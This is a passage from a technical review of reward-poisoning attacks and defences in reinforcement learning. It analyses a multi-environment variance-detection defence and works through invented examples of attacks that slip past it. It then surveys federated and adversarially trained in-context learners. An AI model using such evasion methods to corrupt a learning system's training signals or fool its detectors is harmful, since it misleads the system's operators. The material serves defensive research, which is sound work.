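The detection rule compares two variances across the $n$ environments:

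$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n (R_i-\bar R)^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(U)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n (U_i-\bar U)^2 .$$

$R_i$ is the reward the agent observes in environment $i$, and $U_i$ is the reward it would expect there without poisoning. $\bar R$ and $\bar U$ are the averages over all environments. The agent concludes that someone has poisoned its rewards if

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)}>h$$

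for some threshold $h$.

In the three cities, the true click rates for local news are 58, 60 and 62, with a variance of 4. After the attack, the agent observes 58, 30 and 62, with a variance of 304. The ratio of the second variance to the first is 76, so the attack would be detected with any threshold below 76.

Applying the rule requires knowing the $U_i$, and Bouhaddi and Adi don't explain where these values would come from. An owner who knew that the second city's click rate should be 60% could simply compare it with the observed 30%. That check would also identify the poisoned city, which the variance ratio cannot do. If the owner knew the expected reward of every action in advance, the agent would have much less to learn. The owner might estimate the $U_i$ from an earlier period known to be clean, but readers' tastes may have changed since then.

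The paper also doesn't specify whether $R_i$ is the reward for one action, an average over many steps, or the total for an episode. Bouhaddi and Adi give no value for $h$ and no method of choosing one, although it has to be high enough to allow for chance variation and low enough to catch an attack. No equation connects the alarm to the averaging rule, so the weights $\mu_i$ stay the same whether or not the agent detects poisoning.

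### Different transitions or different rewards?

The paper says in one place that the environments differ in their transition probabilities and in another that they differ in their reward structures, which would be quite different defences.

If the environments differ only in their transitions, the task is the same in all of them but the conditions vary, as in domain randomisation. A given action in a given state then has the same expected reward in every environment. So if $R_i$ is the reward for one action in one state, $\mathrm{Var}(U)$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. The rule would have to use something like total reward per episode, which can vary with the transitions.

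If the rewards differ, what is best in one environment may be bad in another. Suppose nobody attacks, but readers in the second city really prefer gossip, clicking on it 60% of the time and on local news only 30%. The averages are then 50% for local news and about 47% for gossip, so the app shows local news in all three cities. In the second, it gets 30 fewer clicks per hundred displays than it would with gossip. Local news has the same observed click rates as in the poisoned example, so the agent needs the $U_i$ to distinguish an attack from a difference in taste.

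### The assumption behind both rules

Both rules depend on the assumption that an attacker cannot poison all the rewards in all the environments. Bouhaddi and Adi justify it by arguing that the attacker has to hold back to avoid detection. But they expect detection to work because poisoning only some of the rewards raises the variance, so their argument is circular.

The assumption needs independent support, such as separate reward channels that an attacker would have to break into one by one. Whether a system has these depends on its design. Bots that click on gossip in one city don't affect the other cities' records, but malware on the server that collects clicks from every city can alter them all. The attacker in the paper's threat model seems closer to the malware, because it sits between the agent and its environment. The model doesn't limit how many environments the attacker can reach.

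Even if the assumption is true, it rules out less than the defence needs. It still allows an attacker to poison nine environments out of ten. An attacker with a partial target policy also does not need to change every reward in an environment, since changing those in and around a few target states may be enough. One could calculate how much such an attacker can do without triggering the variance rule, but the paper does not.

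### The evidence so far

Bouhaddi and Adi's 2023 paper presents a threat model, an averaging rule and a detection rule, with an informal argument for why the rules should help. It reports no experiments and states no theorem, although its introduction says that experimental results demonstrate the approach's effectiveness and its conclusion says that the approach comes with "provable guarantees". The closing paragraph lists experiments, including a comparison with existing defences, as future work. The only constrained optimisation problem among the paper's equations is the attacker's, although the abstract promises an optimisation framework that derives a defence policy.

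The introduction also lists adversarial training as part of the defence, but the equations for the defence don't include it. Other researchers have tested a related idea, in which a learner trains on many poisoned tasks so that it can cope with false rewards in new ones.

Bouhaddi and Adi returned to the subject in *When Rewards Deceive: Counteracting Reward Poisoning on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which IEEE published in 2024 in the proceedings of its conference on cyber security and resilience. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cite it as one of three examples of "robust training and detection schemes", along with the two defences that work back from poisoned rewards.

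Variance has since been used in a defence for computers that train models by exchanging information directly with one another, where several participants may collude to corrupt the result. In *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, Bouhaddi and Adi (2025) use it to judge which participants to trust, along with a threshold and a mechanism for recovering from damage. They report that this defence improved robustness in simulations. Those simulations concern untrustworthy participants, so they don't test whether averaging Q-values or comparing reward variances would protect a reinforcement learner.

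## What would it take to defeat the multi-environment defence?

An attacker can beat the averaging rule by poisoning one environment heavily or several lightly, sometimes without setting off the variance alarm. The calculations between here and the research on federated learning are not from Bouhaddi and Adi, and they use small invented examples without sampling noise.

### Shifting the average

Suppose that $n$ environments have equal weight, and that in each of them the best action's Q-value is $g$ above that of the attacker's target action. The attacker poisons $k$ environments and moves the gap by $D$ in each. The average gap falls to $g-kD/n$, so the agent switches to the target action when

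$$D>\frac{ng}{k}.$$

With five environments and a gap of 1, an attacker who can poison only one environment needs $D$ above 5. If the agent trained in that environment alone, $D$ above 1 would be enough. If $D$ cannot exceed 2, poisoning two environments still leaves an average gap of 0.2, so the attacker has to poison a third.

However, the attacker may not have to change the rewards by any more in total. The penalty in the poisoned environment has to be five times as large, but the agent spends only a fifth of its time there. If the agent tries the unwanted action as often across five environments as it would in one, the changes add up to the same total. Averaging therefore helps mainly when something limits the size of each change.

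A per-step limit of $\Delta$ does this. As in the stay-or-leave example, the attacker can do no more than lower every reward that follows one action and raise every reward that follows the other:

$$D\ \le\ \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Delta=0.1$, $D$ is at most 2, as in the example above. With $\gamma=0.99$, it can be as high as 20, and poisoning one environment out of five is easily enough to defeat the defence. The attacker can reach these values only if the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. If both lead to the same next state, changes to later rewards cancel out, and $D$ is at most $2\Delta$.

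A fixed reward range also limits $D$. In the news app with three cities, where readers click on local news about 60% of the time and on gossip 40%, deleting every click on local news in the second city lowers its average across the cities to 40%. A few fake clicks on gossip would then put gossip ahead. An attacker in one city can at most make local news look like 0% and gossip like 100%, which moves the gap there from 0.2 to −1. With seven or more similar cities, that wouldn't change the average ranking.

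### Using a median instead

The defender could calculate the gap between two actions in each environment and take the median of these gaps. If an attacker poisons two environments out of five, the other three still have a gap of 1, and so does the median, however large the changes are. The table shows how far the attacker has to move the gap in each poisoned environment:

| Environments poisoned, out of 5 | Mean of the gaps | Median of the gaps |
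|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 5 | No change is enough |
| 2 | More than 2.5 | No change is enough |
| 3 | More than 1.67 | More than 1 |
| 4 | More than 1.25 | More than 1 |
| 5 | More than 1 | More than 1 |

An attacker who controls a majority of the environments needs smaller changes to defeat the median than the mean, because the uncorrupted environments don't affect the median.

The defender has to subtract one action's value from the other's in each environment before taking the median. Suppose action A is worth 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 in the five environments, and action B is always worth 1 less. An attacker in the last two environments can make A look worthless there and B look extremely valuable. The median for A then drops from 21 to 1 while the median for B stays at 20, so a defender who compares the medians would choose B. The difference is still 1 in favour of A in the other three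 environments, so the median difference is also 1, and a defender who uses it would choose A.

With three or more actions, comparing pairs can also give a circular result, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This cannot happen if most environments are honest and the same action is best in all the honest ones, because that action then wins all its comparisons.

### Getting past the variance rule

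Suppose the expected clean rewards in five environments are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their variance is 2.5. The defender raises an alarm if the variance of the observed rewards is more than twice that.

| Attack | Observed rewards | Variance ratio | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 in the last environment | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 3.88 | Yes |
| Subtract 4 in the last environment | 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.68 | No |
| Add 3 in every environment | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | No |

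The second attack is consistent with Bouhaddi and Adi's assumption that an attacker cannot poison every environment. It escapes because moving an unusually high reward closer to the others shrinks the spread. If the attacker changes the last reward by $d$, the ratio is $1+0.4d+0.08d^2$, which stays below 2 for any increase up to about 1.8 and any decrease up to about 6.8.

One attack can defeat both rules. Suppose the best action pays the five clean rewards, the target action pays 1 less in each environment, and later rewards are ignored. The best action then averages 3 and the target action 2. The attacker lowers the best action's reward by 2.6 in the two environments that pay most. The observed rewards become 1, 2, 3, 1.4 and 2.4, all within the original range. Their average is 1.96, which is below 2, so the agent prefers the target action. The variance ratio is only 0.25.

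A defender could also flag an attack when the ratio is too low, say below 0.5. That would catch this attack, but the attacker could instead subtract 5.1 from the reward in the last environment only. The target action would still come out best, with a ratio of 1.04. The false reward would be −0.1, so a range check would expose the attack if genuine rewards cannot be negative.

The rule can also raise false alarms. If each observed reward is a single value with a noise variance of 2.5, the ratio averages 2 when nobody attacks. Averaging many rewards per environment removes most of this noise.

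A defender who compared each environment with its own expected reward would catch all these attacks. For a click rate near 60%, an average over 10,000 displays has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a drop of a few points in one city would stand out whether it raised or lowered the variance.

### Disagreement, pooled data and shared channels

The discussion so far has assumed that the same action is best in every environment. If action A instead leads by 1 in three environments and trails by 1 in the other two, its average lead is only 0.2. An attacker can then reverse the choice by moving the gap by just over 1 in a single environment, which is no harder than attacking a learner with no defence. Using the median instead of the average doesn't help, because the same attack leaves A ahead in only two of the five environments.

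Differences between environments also reduce performance when there is no attack. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), which concerns robot navigation, cites an earlier result that averaging policies across environments produces a worse solution the more the environments differ. A designer who adds variety to improve generalisation may therefore weaken the protection against false rewards.

Engineers often train one network on pooled data from all the environments, which is simpler than keeping separate Q-values. A network trained to reduce squared error learns an average weighted by how much data each environment supplies. If one environment out of five visits a state ten times as often as each of the others, it supplies 10/14 of the data for that state. To shift the average gap by 1, an attacker in that environment needs to move its gap by only 1.4, compared with 5 under equal weights. Pooling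 also prevents the defender from taking a median across environments, unless they record which environment each reward came from.

If an attacker breaks into a reward channel that all the environments share, $D$ only has to exceed $g$. Partial sharing can also defeat the defence. If the clicks from five cities pass through two servers, taking the median does not protect the learner reliably, because one server must handle at least three of the cities, which is a majority.

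### One poisoned learner among many

Researchers have tested similar combination rules in federated reinforcement learning. There, several agents each learn in their own environment, or their own copy of a shared one, and a server combines their updates into a common policy without seeing the raw data. A corrupted agent in this setting is much like a poisoned environment. Many of these studies let a corrupted agent send the server anything, which gives it more power than falsifying rewards would.

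*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) studies an attacker who falsifies rewards. The attacker controls one or more agents but does not know the environment's rewards or transitions in advance. It calculates how each reward affects its agent's training objective and changes the rewards in the most damaging direction. If the learner uses a "critic", a network that estimates future reward, the attacker trains a private critic on the true rewards to guide the attack and a public critic on the false rewards to send to the server.

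One poisoned agent can provably lower the group's objective when the server takes a plain average. The proof covers a single round of poisoning with one local update per agent. It assumes that the poisoning points in a harmful direction and that the changes are below a limit that shrinks as the group grows. It does not show how bad the final policy will be.

In the experiments, the attacker's budget limited the Euclidean length of the change to a whole sequence of rewards. With a budget of 1, one attacker could disrupt groups of three or four agents on tasks such as CartPole and HalfCheetah. For the simpler of the two learning algorithms, these were the largest groups it could poison. With a budget of 100, one attacker could disrupt a group of at least 100. With a budget of 1, a fixed proportion of attackers was enough to poison CartPole groups of every size from 4 to 100.

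These results fit the formula $D>ng/k$, in which a single attacker needs larger changes as the group grows, but attackers who make up a fixed proportion of the group do not. The larger budget is conspicuous, though. Spread evenly over 300 steps, it changes each reward by about 5.8, while a true CartPole reward is 1.

Ma and colleagues also tried a defence in which the server tests every agent's policy and weights it by its average reward. In groups of two, this recovered part of the lost performance, but HalfCheetah remained vulnerable. The server needs true rewards to run these tests. The formula also fails when average rewards are negative, because it divides each policy's average by the sum of all the averages. Policies that average −100 and −300 would get weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so the worse policy would count for more.

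### Filters and votes

A server can also discard suspicious updates before averaging. In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021), each agent sends a gradient, the direction in which its data suggests changing the policy. The server's filter, part of an algorithm called FedPG-BR, works as follows:

1. It finds the gradients that lie close to more than half of all the gradients.
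2. It picks the one nearest to the average of this group.
3. It keeps every gradient within a set distance of that one, and averages them.

The filter first uses a narrow distance. If too few gradients pass, it repeats the process with a wider distance that is guaranteed to include every honest agent's gradient. A false gradient can still pass, but only if it is fairly close to the true one.

Fan and colleagues prove that the method converges if fewer than half the agents are corrupt. To reach a given accuracy, each of $K$ agents needs a number of episodes proportional to $K^{-2/3}+\alpha^{4/3}$, where $\alpha$ is the corrupt share. Ignoring constants, this is 1 for an agent learning alone, 0.22 for each of ten honest agents, and 0.42 if three of the ten are corrupt. The theorem guarantees only a policy that small adjustments no longer noticeably improve, which may be far from the best one.

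The FedPG-BR experiments used ten agents, three of them corrupt. When the corrupt agents sent random noise, acted at random or reversed their gradients, ordinary federated methods did worse than a single agent, while FedPG-BR performed about as well as it did with ten honest agents. Attackers who knew FedPG-BR's filter and aimed for the edge of what it accepts reduced performance only slightly.

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) later tested a stronger attack in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, using false updates chosen to turn the combined update as far as possible from its original direction. With 9 of 30 agents corrupt, this cut FedPG-BR's score on CartPole from 500 to 101.4. When the attackers knew only their own updates and the server's combination rule, the score was 242.6. Fan and colleagues' tests therefore provide little evidence about the worst an informed attacker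 can do.

Fang and colleagues responded by dividing the agents into five groups, training a separate policy in each, and choosing every action by majority vote, which brought the score back to 500. Voting across environments instead of groups of agents would be a natural replacement for Bouhaddi and Adi's average. With two actions and an odd number of environments, voting gives the same result as the median of the gaps.

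They also prove that the number of corrupt agents the vote can tolerate in a given state is about half the difference between the votes for the most popular action and the runner-up. If all five groups agree, the vote tolerates two corrupt agents, since each can spoil at most one group. If the groups split three to two, it tolerates none.

The experiments had nine corrupt agents, far more than the theorem covers, so most of the protection must have come from the robust rule each group used to combine its agents' updates. Voting between groups remained vulnerable when each group used a plain average instead.

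For continuous actions, the method replaces the vote with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposed actions. Two corrupt agents in separate groups can move the combined action by at most $6w$, where $w$ is the largest distance between any group's action and the combined action before the attack. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the groups disagree more.

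Fang and colleagues ran one test in which agents received different rewards for the same action, and their method still worked. But they made the rewards differ by adding random noise, which doesn't change which action is best on average. The test therefore doesn't cover environments where the best action differs.

Filtering and voting usually require a server that everyone can trust. FedPG-BR's server also collects some experience of its own, so it has a source of true rewards. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan and Fan, 2024) gave the first fault-tolerant method that works without a central server. This removes a single point of failure in combining the updates, but a shared source of rewards would still be a single point of failure.

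### Guarantees that improve with more data

If an attacker permanently falsifies a fixed share of the rewards, a learner in a single environment cannot recover. It can recover with several sources if enough of them are uncorrupted and they all describe the same environment.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a learner on this principle in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. For each state and action, every agent reports an average and the number of observations behind it. The server draws a confidence interval around each average, finds the largest set of intervals that share a point, and combines only the averages in that set. As honest agents collect more data, their intervals shrink, and a false report has to be closer to the truth to avoid rejection.

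The server also caps the weight of the agents that report the most data. Chen and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because the server cannot distinguish an honest agent with a huge amount of data from a dishonest one. For the same reason, a defender should hesitate to give one environment a large weight just because it supplies more experience.

For $m$ agents with a corrupt share $\alpha$ of up to about a third, the honest agents' total regret over $K$ episodes is proportional to

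$$(1+\alpha\sqrt m)\sqrt{mK},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the task. The average regret per episode tends to zero even though the attack never stops. With three corrupt agents out of ten, the first factor is about 1.95, so the bound is roughly double what it would be without corruption. They also give a version for stored logs, whose error disappears with more data if enough agents have covered the states that matter.

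Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to Q-learning. In *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), agents average many observations before reporting. The server sorts the reports into groups, averages each group and takes the median. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, use a trimmed mean instead and obtain a smaller error:

$$\text{error}\ \approx\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt T}$$

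for $N$ agents with $T$ observations each, of which a share $\varepsilon$ are corrupt. (This leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for rarely visited states.) With 2,000 agents and 1% corrupt, the error is about 3% of what one agent would have alone. The earlier method has $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$, which gives about 12%. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid an error of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt T$, so the newer bound is close to the best possible.

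Not every agent has to visit every state, but a majority of those that try a particular action in a particular state must be honest. Similarly, in multi-environment training, if only three out of five environments reach the attacker's target state, poisoning two of those three is enough to control the median there.

In the simulations, two corrupt agents out of 2,000 made plain averaging unusable, while the trimmed mean remained stable. But the corrupt agents added 10,000 to their reports, when true rewards were between -10 and 10. If they could only falsify rewards within that range, they could shift the averaged Q-values by at most about 0.07, given the simulation's discount factor of 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that plain averaging is unsafe against arbitrary messages, but not that two agents could do the same damage with believable false rewards.

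Fan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Maity and Mitra all assume that honest agents face the same MDP. The three cities' true click rates for local news differ (58%, 60% and 62%), so Chen and colleagues' method would eventually reject honest reports even without an attack. After a million displays of local news per city, the method's 95% confidence intervals would extend only about 0.15 percentage points either side of each average. None of them would overlap, so the server would keep one city's report and reject the other two.

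## Does training on many poisoned tasks produce a robust learner?

Bouhaddi and Adi's learner averages what it learns in several environments, in the hope that an attacker reaches only some of them. A designer can also poison many environments deliberately, so that the learner practises acting well despite false rewards. Researchers have tested this with learners whose weights no longer change but which still adapt to each new task.

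### Learning from the context

A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, produces an output that depends on a sequence called its context. When a transformer is used for in-context reinforcement learning, the context is a record of the states, actions and rewards so far, and the output is the agent's next action. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the agent performs better as the context fills with information about the task, although its weights stay the same.

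Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a model of this kind, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Its training examples come from many different tasks:

1. The designer draws a task, which is an MDP, from a distribution of tasks.
2. An agent interacts with the task and keeps a record $D$. The agent may act well, badly or at random.
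3. The designer picks a state $s$ and supplies the optimal action $a^\star$ for it.
4. The transformer learns to predict $a^\star$ from $s$ and the record.

If $M_\theta$ is the transformer's probability for an action and $D_j$ contains the first $j$ entries of the record, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_j \log M_\theta(a^\star\mid s,D_j)\Big].$$

A news company could train such a model on thousands of simulated cities, some where readers prefer local news and others where they prefer gossip. In a new city, the model starts with an empty log and tries both. As clicks arrive, it settles on the more popular kind. Although the training objective has no explicit term for exploration, Lee and colleagues found that DPT explored about as well as hand-designed bandit algorithms.

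Someone who deletes clicks from the new city's log can mislead this app long after its training has ended. The damage is confined to the log, so replacing the false entries would undo it at once, whereas a poisoned Q-learner has to unlearn its false values step by step.

### One attacker for every training task

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) train a DPT to withstand reward poisoning attacks in *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?* They revised the paper for ICML 2026 as *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. The results below are from the 2026 version unless stated otherwise.

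At each step $h$, the learner sees

$$\tilde r_h=\begin{cases} r_h^\dagger & \text{with probability } \varepsilon\\ \bar r_h & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar r_h$ is the true reward, $r_h^\dagger$ is the attacker's replacement and $\varepsilon$ is now the chance of corruption. The attacker sees the state, the action and the true reward. A fixed attacker always makes the same change for a given state and action, while an adaptive one also takes the history of the episode into account.

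The attacker wants the learner to collect as little true reward as possible, and has no target policy. Leaving out a similar penalty on the variance of the false rewards, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_h \bar r_h\Big]-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \lVert\mu_\phi-\mu_{\bar R}\rVert_2-B\big).$$

Here $\mu_\phi$ and $\mu_{\bar R}$ are the tables of average false and true rewards, $B$ is the budget and $\lambda$ is 10. With a budget of 3 in a five-action bandit, the attacker can subtract 3 from one action's reward or about 1.34 from all five without a penalty. The budget is soft, so the attacker can exceed it by 1 for a penalty of 10, which is worthwhile if doing so reduces the learner's true reward by more than 10.

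Training starts with an ordinary DPT and 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. Every round has three parts:

1. The learner acts in all the tasks while the attackers falsify some of its rewards. The learner's record contains the rewards it saw, and the attacker's record contains the true ones.
2. Each attacker improves its attack with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.
3. The learner trains to predict the optimal actions from its poisoned records. These actions come from an "oracle", a source that knows the right answer for each task.

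The resulting model is called AT-DPT, for "adversarially trained" DPT. Sasnauskas and colleagues look for an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, but they don't prove that the loop reaches one. For fixed attacks on bandits, the extra training took 0.4 hours on one graphics processor, after 3.4 hours of ordinary pretraining.

*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) also trains a transformer for the worst case, but the adversary is an opponent whose moves affect the true rewards.

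### Why recovery is possible at all

No learner can recover from the earlier bandit attack, which changes every reward for an action by the same amount. Here the attacker cannot choose which rewards it can change, and on average a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of all rewards remain uncorrupted.

Suppose action A's true average reward is 0.8, action B's is 0.6, and individual rewards vary by about 0.3 around the average. An attacker subtracts 3 from A's reward on 40% of steps. A's observed average falls to −0.4, so a learner that compares averages chooses B. But A's rewards form two separate clusters, one around 0.8 and a smaller one around −2.2. A learner that uses the fact that most rewards are unaltered can ignore the smaller cluster. If the attacker subtracts only 0.6, the clusters overlap and are harder to separate, but A's average still drops to 0.56, just below B's.

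Deleted clicks give no such clue. If an attacker deletes 40% of the clicks on local news, a click rate of 60% becomes 36%, which is below gossip's 40%. The learner then has to rely on what it learned in training about typical cities and attackers. For example, if local news had a click rate of at least 50% in every training city, a rate of 36% would be suspicious.

### Results on bandits

The main test used bandits with five actions, each with an average reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The learner took 500 steps. Sasnauskas and colleagues took attackers from a separate training run so that AT-DPT wouldn't be tested on the ones it had trained with. The table gives total regret, averaged over ten repetitions. The percentages are the chance of corruption. All the attackers except the random ones had trained against AT-DPT.

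| Learner | No attack | Fixed, 10% | Fixed, 20% | Fixed, 40% | Adaptive, 40% | Random, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained on fixed attackers | 13.8 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 88.1 | 39.7 |
| AT-DPT, trained on adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 41.4 |
| Ordinary DPT | 12.1 | 22.2 | 34.6 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 37.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 27.8 | 51.6 | 106.3 | 90.2 | 34.1 |
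| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.5 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 104.5 | 90.5 | 34.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 28.8 | 51.6 | 101.3 | 94.3 | 38.2 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 18.9 | 34.6 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 32.0 |

The first column is for learners set up to face 40% corruption. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far. At 40% corruption, all four standard bandit algorithms had more regret against fixed attackers than a learner that always picked the second-best action, which would average about 83. AT-DPT had about a quarter as much regret as the standard algorithms.

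The comparison was not biased against the robust baselines. Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned robust Thompson sampling because it did worse than the ordinary version with the settings its inventors recommend, and they modified crUCB to improve its results. The theoretical guarantees for corruption-robust learners place no useful limit on losses at this level of corruption, because reward errors of 3 on 200 of the 500 steps add up to 600, more than any learner here could lose.

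crUCB uses a trimmed mean, which at 40% corruption discards the highest two fifths and the lowest two fifths of each action's rewards. If the false rewards are all very low, they fill the bottom two fifths, and the remaining fifth consists of true rewards from the lower end of their range. In this bandit, that would make the action look about 0.33 worse than it is, which is twice the typical gap between the best two actions. AT-DPT can learn from its training attackers which rewards to distrust, instead of treating both ends alike. With 10% corruption, where trimming does less harm, crUCB's regret was only about 5 higher than AT-DPT's.

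AT-DPT also coped with attackers trained against other learners. At 40% corruption, its regret was 29.8 against fixed attackers that had trained against Thompson sampling. In a test added in the 2026 version, training with a budget of 1 gave some protection against budgets of 3 and 5.

Training only on fixed attackers did not protect AT-DPT against adaptive ones. Its regret against them was 88.1, about the same as that of the standard algorithms. Training on adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3, more than double that of Thompson sampling. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest training on both kinds of attacker together, but leave this for future work.

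AT-DPT also had no advantage under random attacks, which change each action's reward by a randomly chosen amount. In the 2025 version, its regret was much higher than Thompson sampling's, at 47.0 compared with 19.6. In the 2026 version the difference is smaller, at 39.7 compared with 34.1.

In a second test, on linear bandits with ten actions and two features, AT-DPT had a regret of 2.5 at 40% corruption against attackers trained on it, compared with 70.3 for ordinary DPT and about 37 for both LinUCB and a robust variant. At 20% corruption its regret was 1.4, clearly lower than the 3.9 it had without an attack. One possible explanation is that the attackers mostly target the best actions, so a suspicious reward is evidence that the action is good. An attacker who knew this could mislead the learner by making the rewards of bad actions look suspicious. A stricter test of AT-DPT would therefore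 freeze the finished model and train a new attacker against it, since attackers that train alongside a changing model may not find the final model's weaknesses.

### Results with several states

Darkroom2 is a 5-by-5 grid with two goals, one worth 1 per step and the other worth 2. The agent has 200 steps and must find the goals by exploring. The attacker can add or subtract 1, or leave the reward alone. The table gives the average true reward per episode at 40% corruption:

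| Learner | No attack | Attackers trained on AT-DPT | Attackers trained on DPT | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 267 | 242 | 268 | 258 |
| AT-DPT, 20% of demonstrations suboptimal | 219 | 199 | 219 | 209 |
| Ordinary DPT | 307 | 216 | 144 | 266 |
| Natural policy gradient | 242 | 237 | 244 | 235 |
| Q-learning | 226 | 198 | 239 | 229 |

Attackers trained against ordinary DPT cut DPT's score by more than half but did not harm AT-DPT. Without an attack, however, AT-DPT scored 13% lower than ordinary DPT. Natural policy gradient, which has no special defence, did nearly as well as AT-DPT against the attackers trained against AT-DPT. But it had first practised for 100 episodes in each environment, whereas AT-DPT had to work out the task within a single episode. Attackers aimed specifically at natural policy gradient and Q-learning also did little damage, but they had trained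 for only five rounds, compared with 300 for the other attackers.

In one attack described by Sasnauskas and colleagues, the attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal, so the learner received 3, a value that had never appeared in its pretraining. The learner then stayed in a low-reward state. After one round of training, it ignored the same attack. Some of the harm to an ordinary DPT may therefore come from unfamiliar reward values, which a simple range check would catch.

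In the 2025 version, ordinary DPT scored 124 under random attacks on this grid and AT-DPT scored 220, but in the 2026 version ordinary DPT is slightly ahead.

They also tested AT-DPT in Miniworld, a simulated 3D environment. At 40% corruption, AT-DPT scored 105 and ordinary DPT scored 70, each against attackers trained against it. PPO scored about 84 against either set of attackers after 100 episodes of practice, but neither set had trained against PPO. At 10% corruption, PPO did at least as well as AT-DPT.

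These tasks and models are small. The bandit transformer has four layers and roughly 50,000 weights. According to *Reward Is Enough* (2025), most work on in-context reinforcement learning uses small models trained from scratch for games or robotics.

### Does the variety of tasks help?

Ordinary DPT also trains on a wide range of tasks, yet fixed attackers raised its regret on five-action bandits from 12 to 62, and it did worse than LinUCB on linear bandits. Training on varied tasks therefore gave little protection by itself. The improvement came from training on poisoned records labelled with the correct answers.

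Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves a similar result for a different problem. A simplified transformer sees examples from two classes and must classify a new input, which an attacker has shifted by a limited amount. Each task has its own orientation in space, but all share the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ before rotation. An ordinary classifier weights the features by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, whereas the most robust one uses

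$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ grows with the size of the shift.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 10, so a small shift in the second feature can change the answer. If the attacker can shift the input by 0.22, $\tau$ is 0.25 and the weights become 0.8 and 0.38.

With enough training tasks and examples, a transformer with enough layers that trains against such shifts comes as close as desired to the lowest possible error on new tasks, whereas one that trains without them does not, even with unlimited tasks. Kumano also proves that, under mild conditions, robust training can lower accuracy when nobody attacks, a trade-off similar to AT-DPT's. But the theorem doesn't cover reward poisoning, which corrupts the examples in the context, because its attacker changes only the new input.

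Ideally, a large enough network with unlimited data would minimise the DPT loss by giving each action exactly the probability that it is optimal, given the record. If the training records are poisoned, this probability depends on how the attackers tend to behave. Lee and colleagues use the same idea, for clean data, to show that an ideal DPT performs posterior sampling, the general name for methods like Thompson sampling.

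Real networks fall short of this ideal. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested DPTs on three types of bandit. Neither reordering past rewards nor replacing an action's rewards with others that have the same total should affect a true posterior sampler. DPT failed every test, and a version built to ignore the order still failed when they replaced the rewards. Each test used 5,000 environments, so even a small deviation would show up, and some variants of DPT still chose about as well as Thompson sampling. But the idealised argument can't guarantee how a particular trained network will respond to an attack, even one drawn from the same distribution as its training attackers.

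Training on many tasks has a clear advantage over averaging Q-values when different environments have different best actions. Averaging fails in that case, but a DPT needs such differences because they force it to use the record to identify the task. It is unclear how many tasks it needs, since Sasnauskas and colleagues used 200 throughout.

### When the attacker reaches the training tasks

AT-DPT depends on a training process that nobody has tampered with. The designer controls all the attackers during training, and needs clean tasks and correct optimal actions. Bouhaddi and Adi's attacker poisons the rewards during training, when AT-DPT has no protection. If the designer worked out the "optimal" actions from falsified rewards, the transformer would learn to recommend the actions the attacker wanted.

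This could easily happen. Where the optimal actions are unknown, Lee and colleagues suggest finding them by running a learner with near-optimal regret on each task. Such a learner is a no-regret learner, which an attacker can steer with sublinear total corruption. The suboptimal demonstrations in the 2026 paper give a rough idea of the consequences. With 20% of them suboptimal, AT-DPT did worse on Darkroom2 than ordinary DPT against the same attackers (199 compared with 216). With 10%, it still did slightly better, at 225. An attacker who chose the suboptimal actions to favour one policy might do more harm.

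The attackers in training also aimed only to lower the reward. A seller who gets a recommender to show one of two equally popular products over the other does not lower the reward, so AT-DPT's training does not include that kind of attack.

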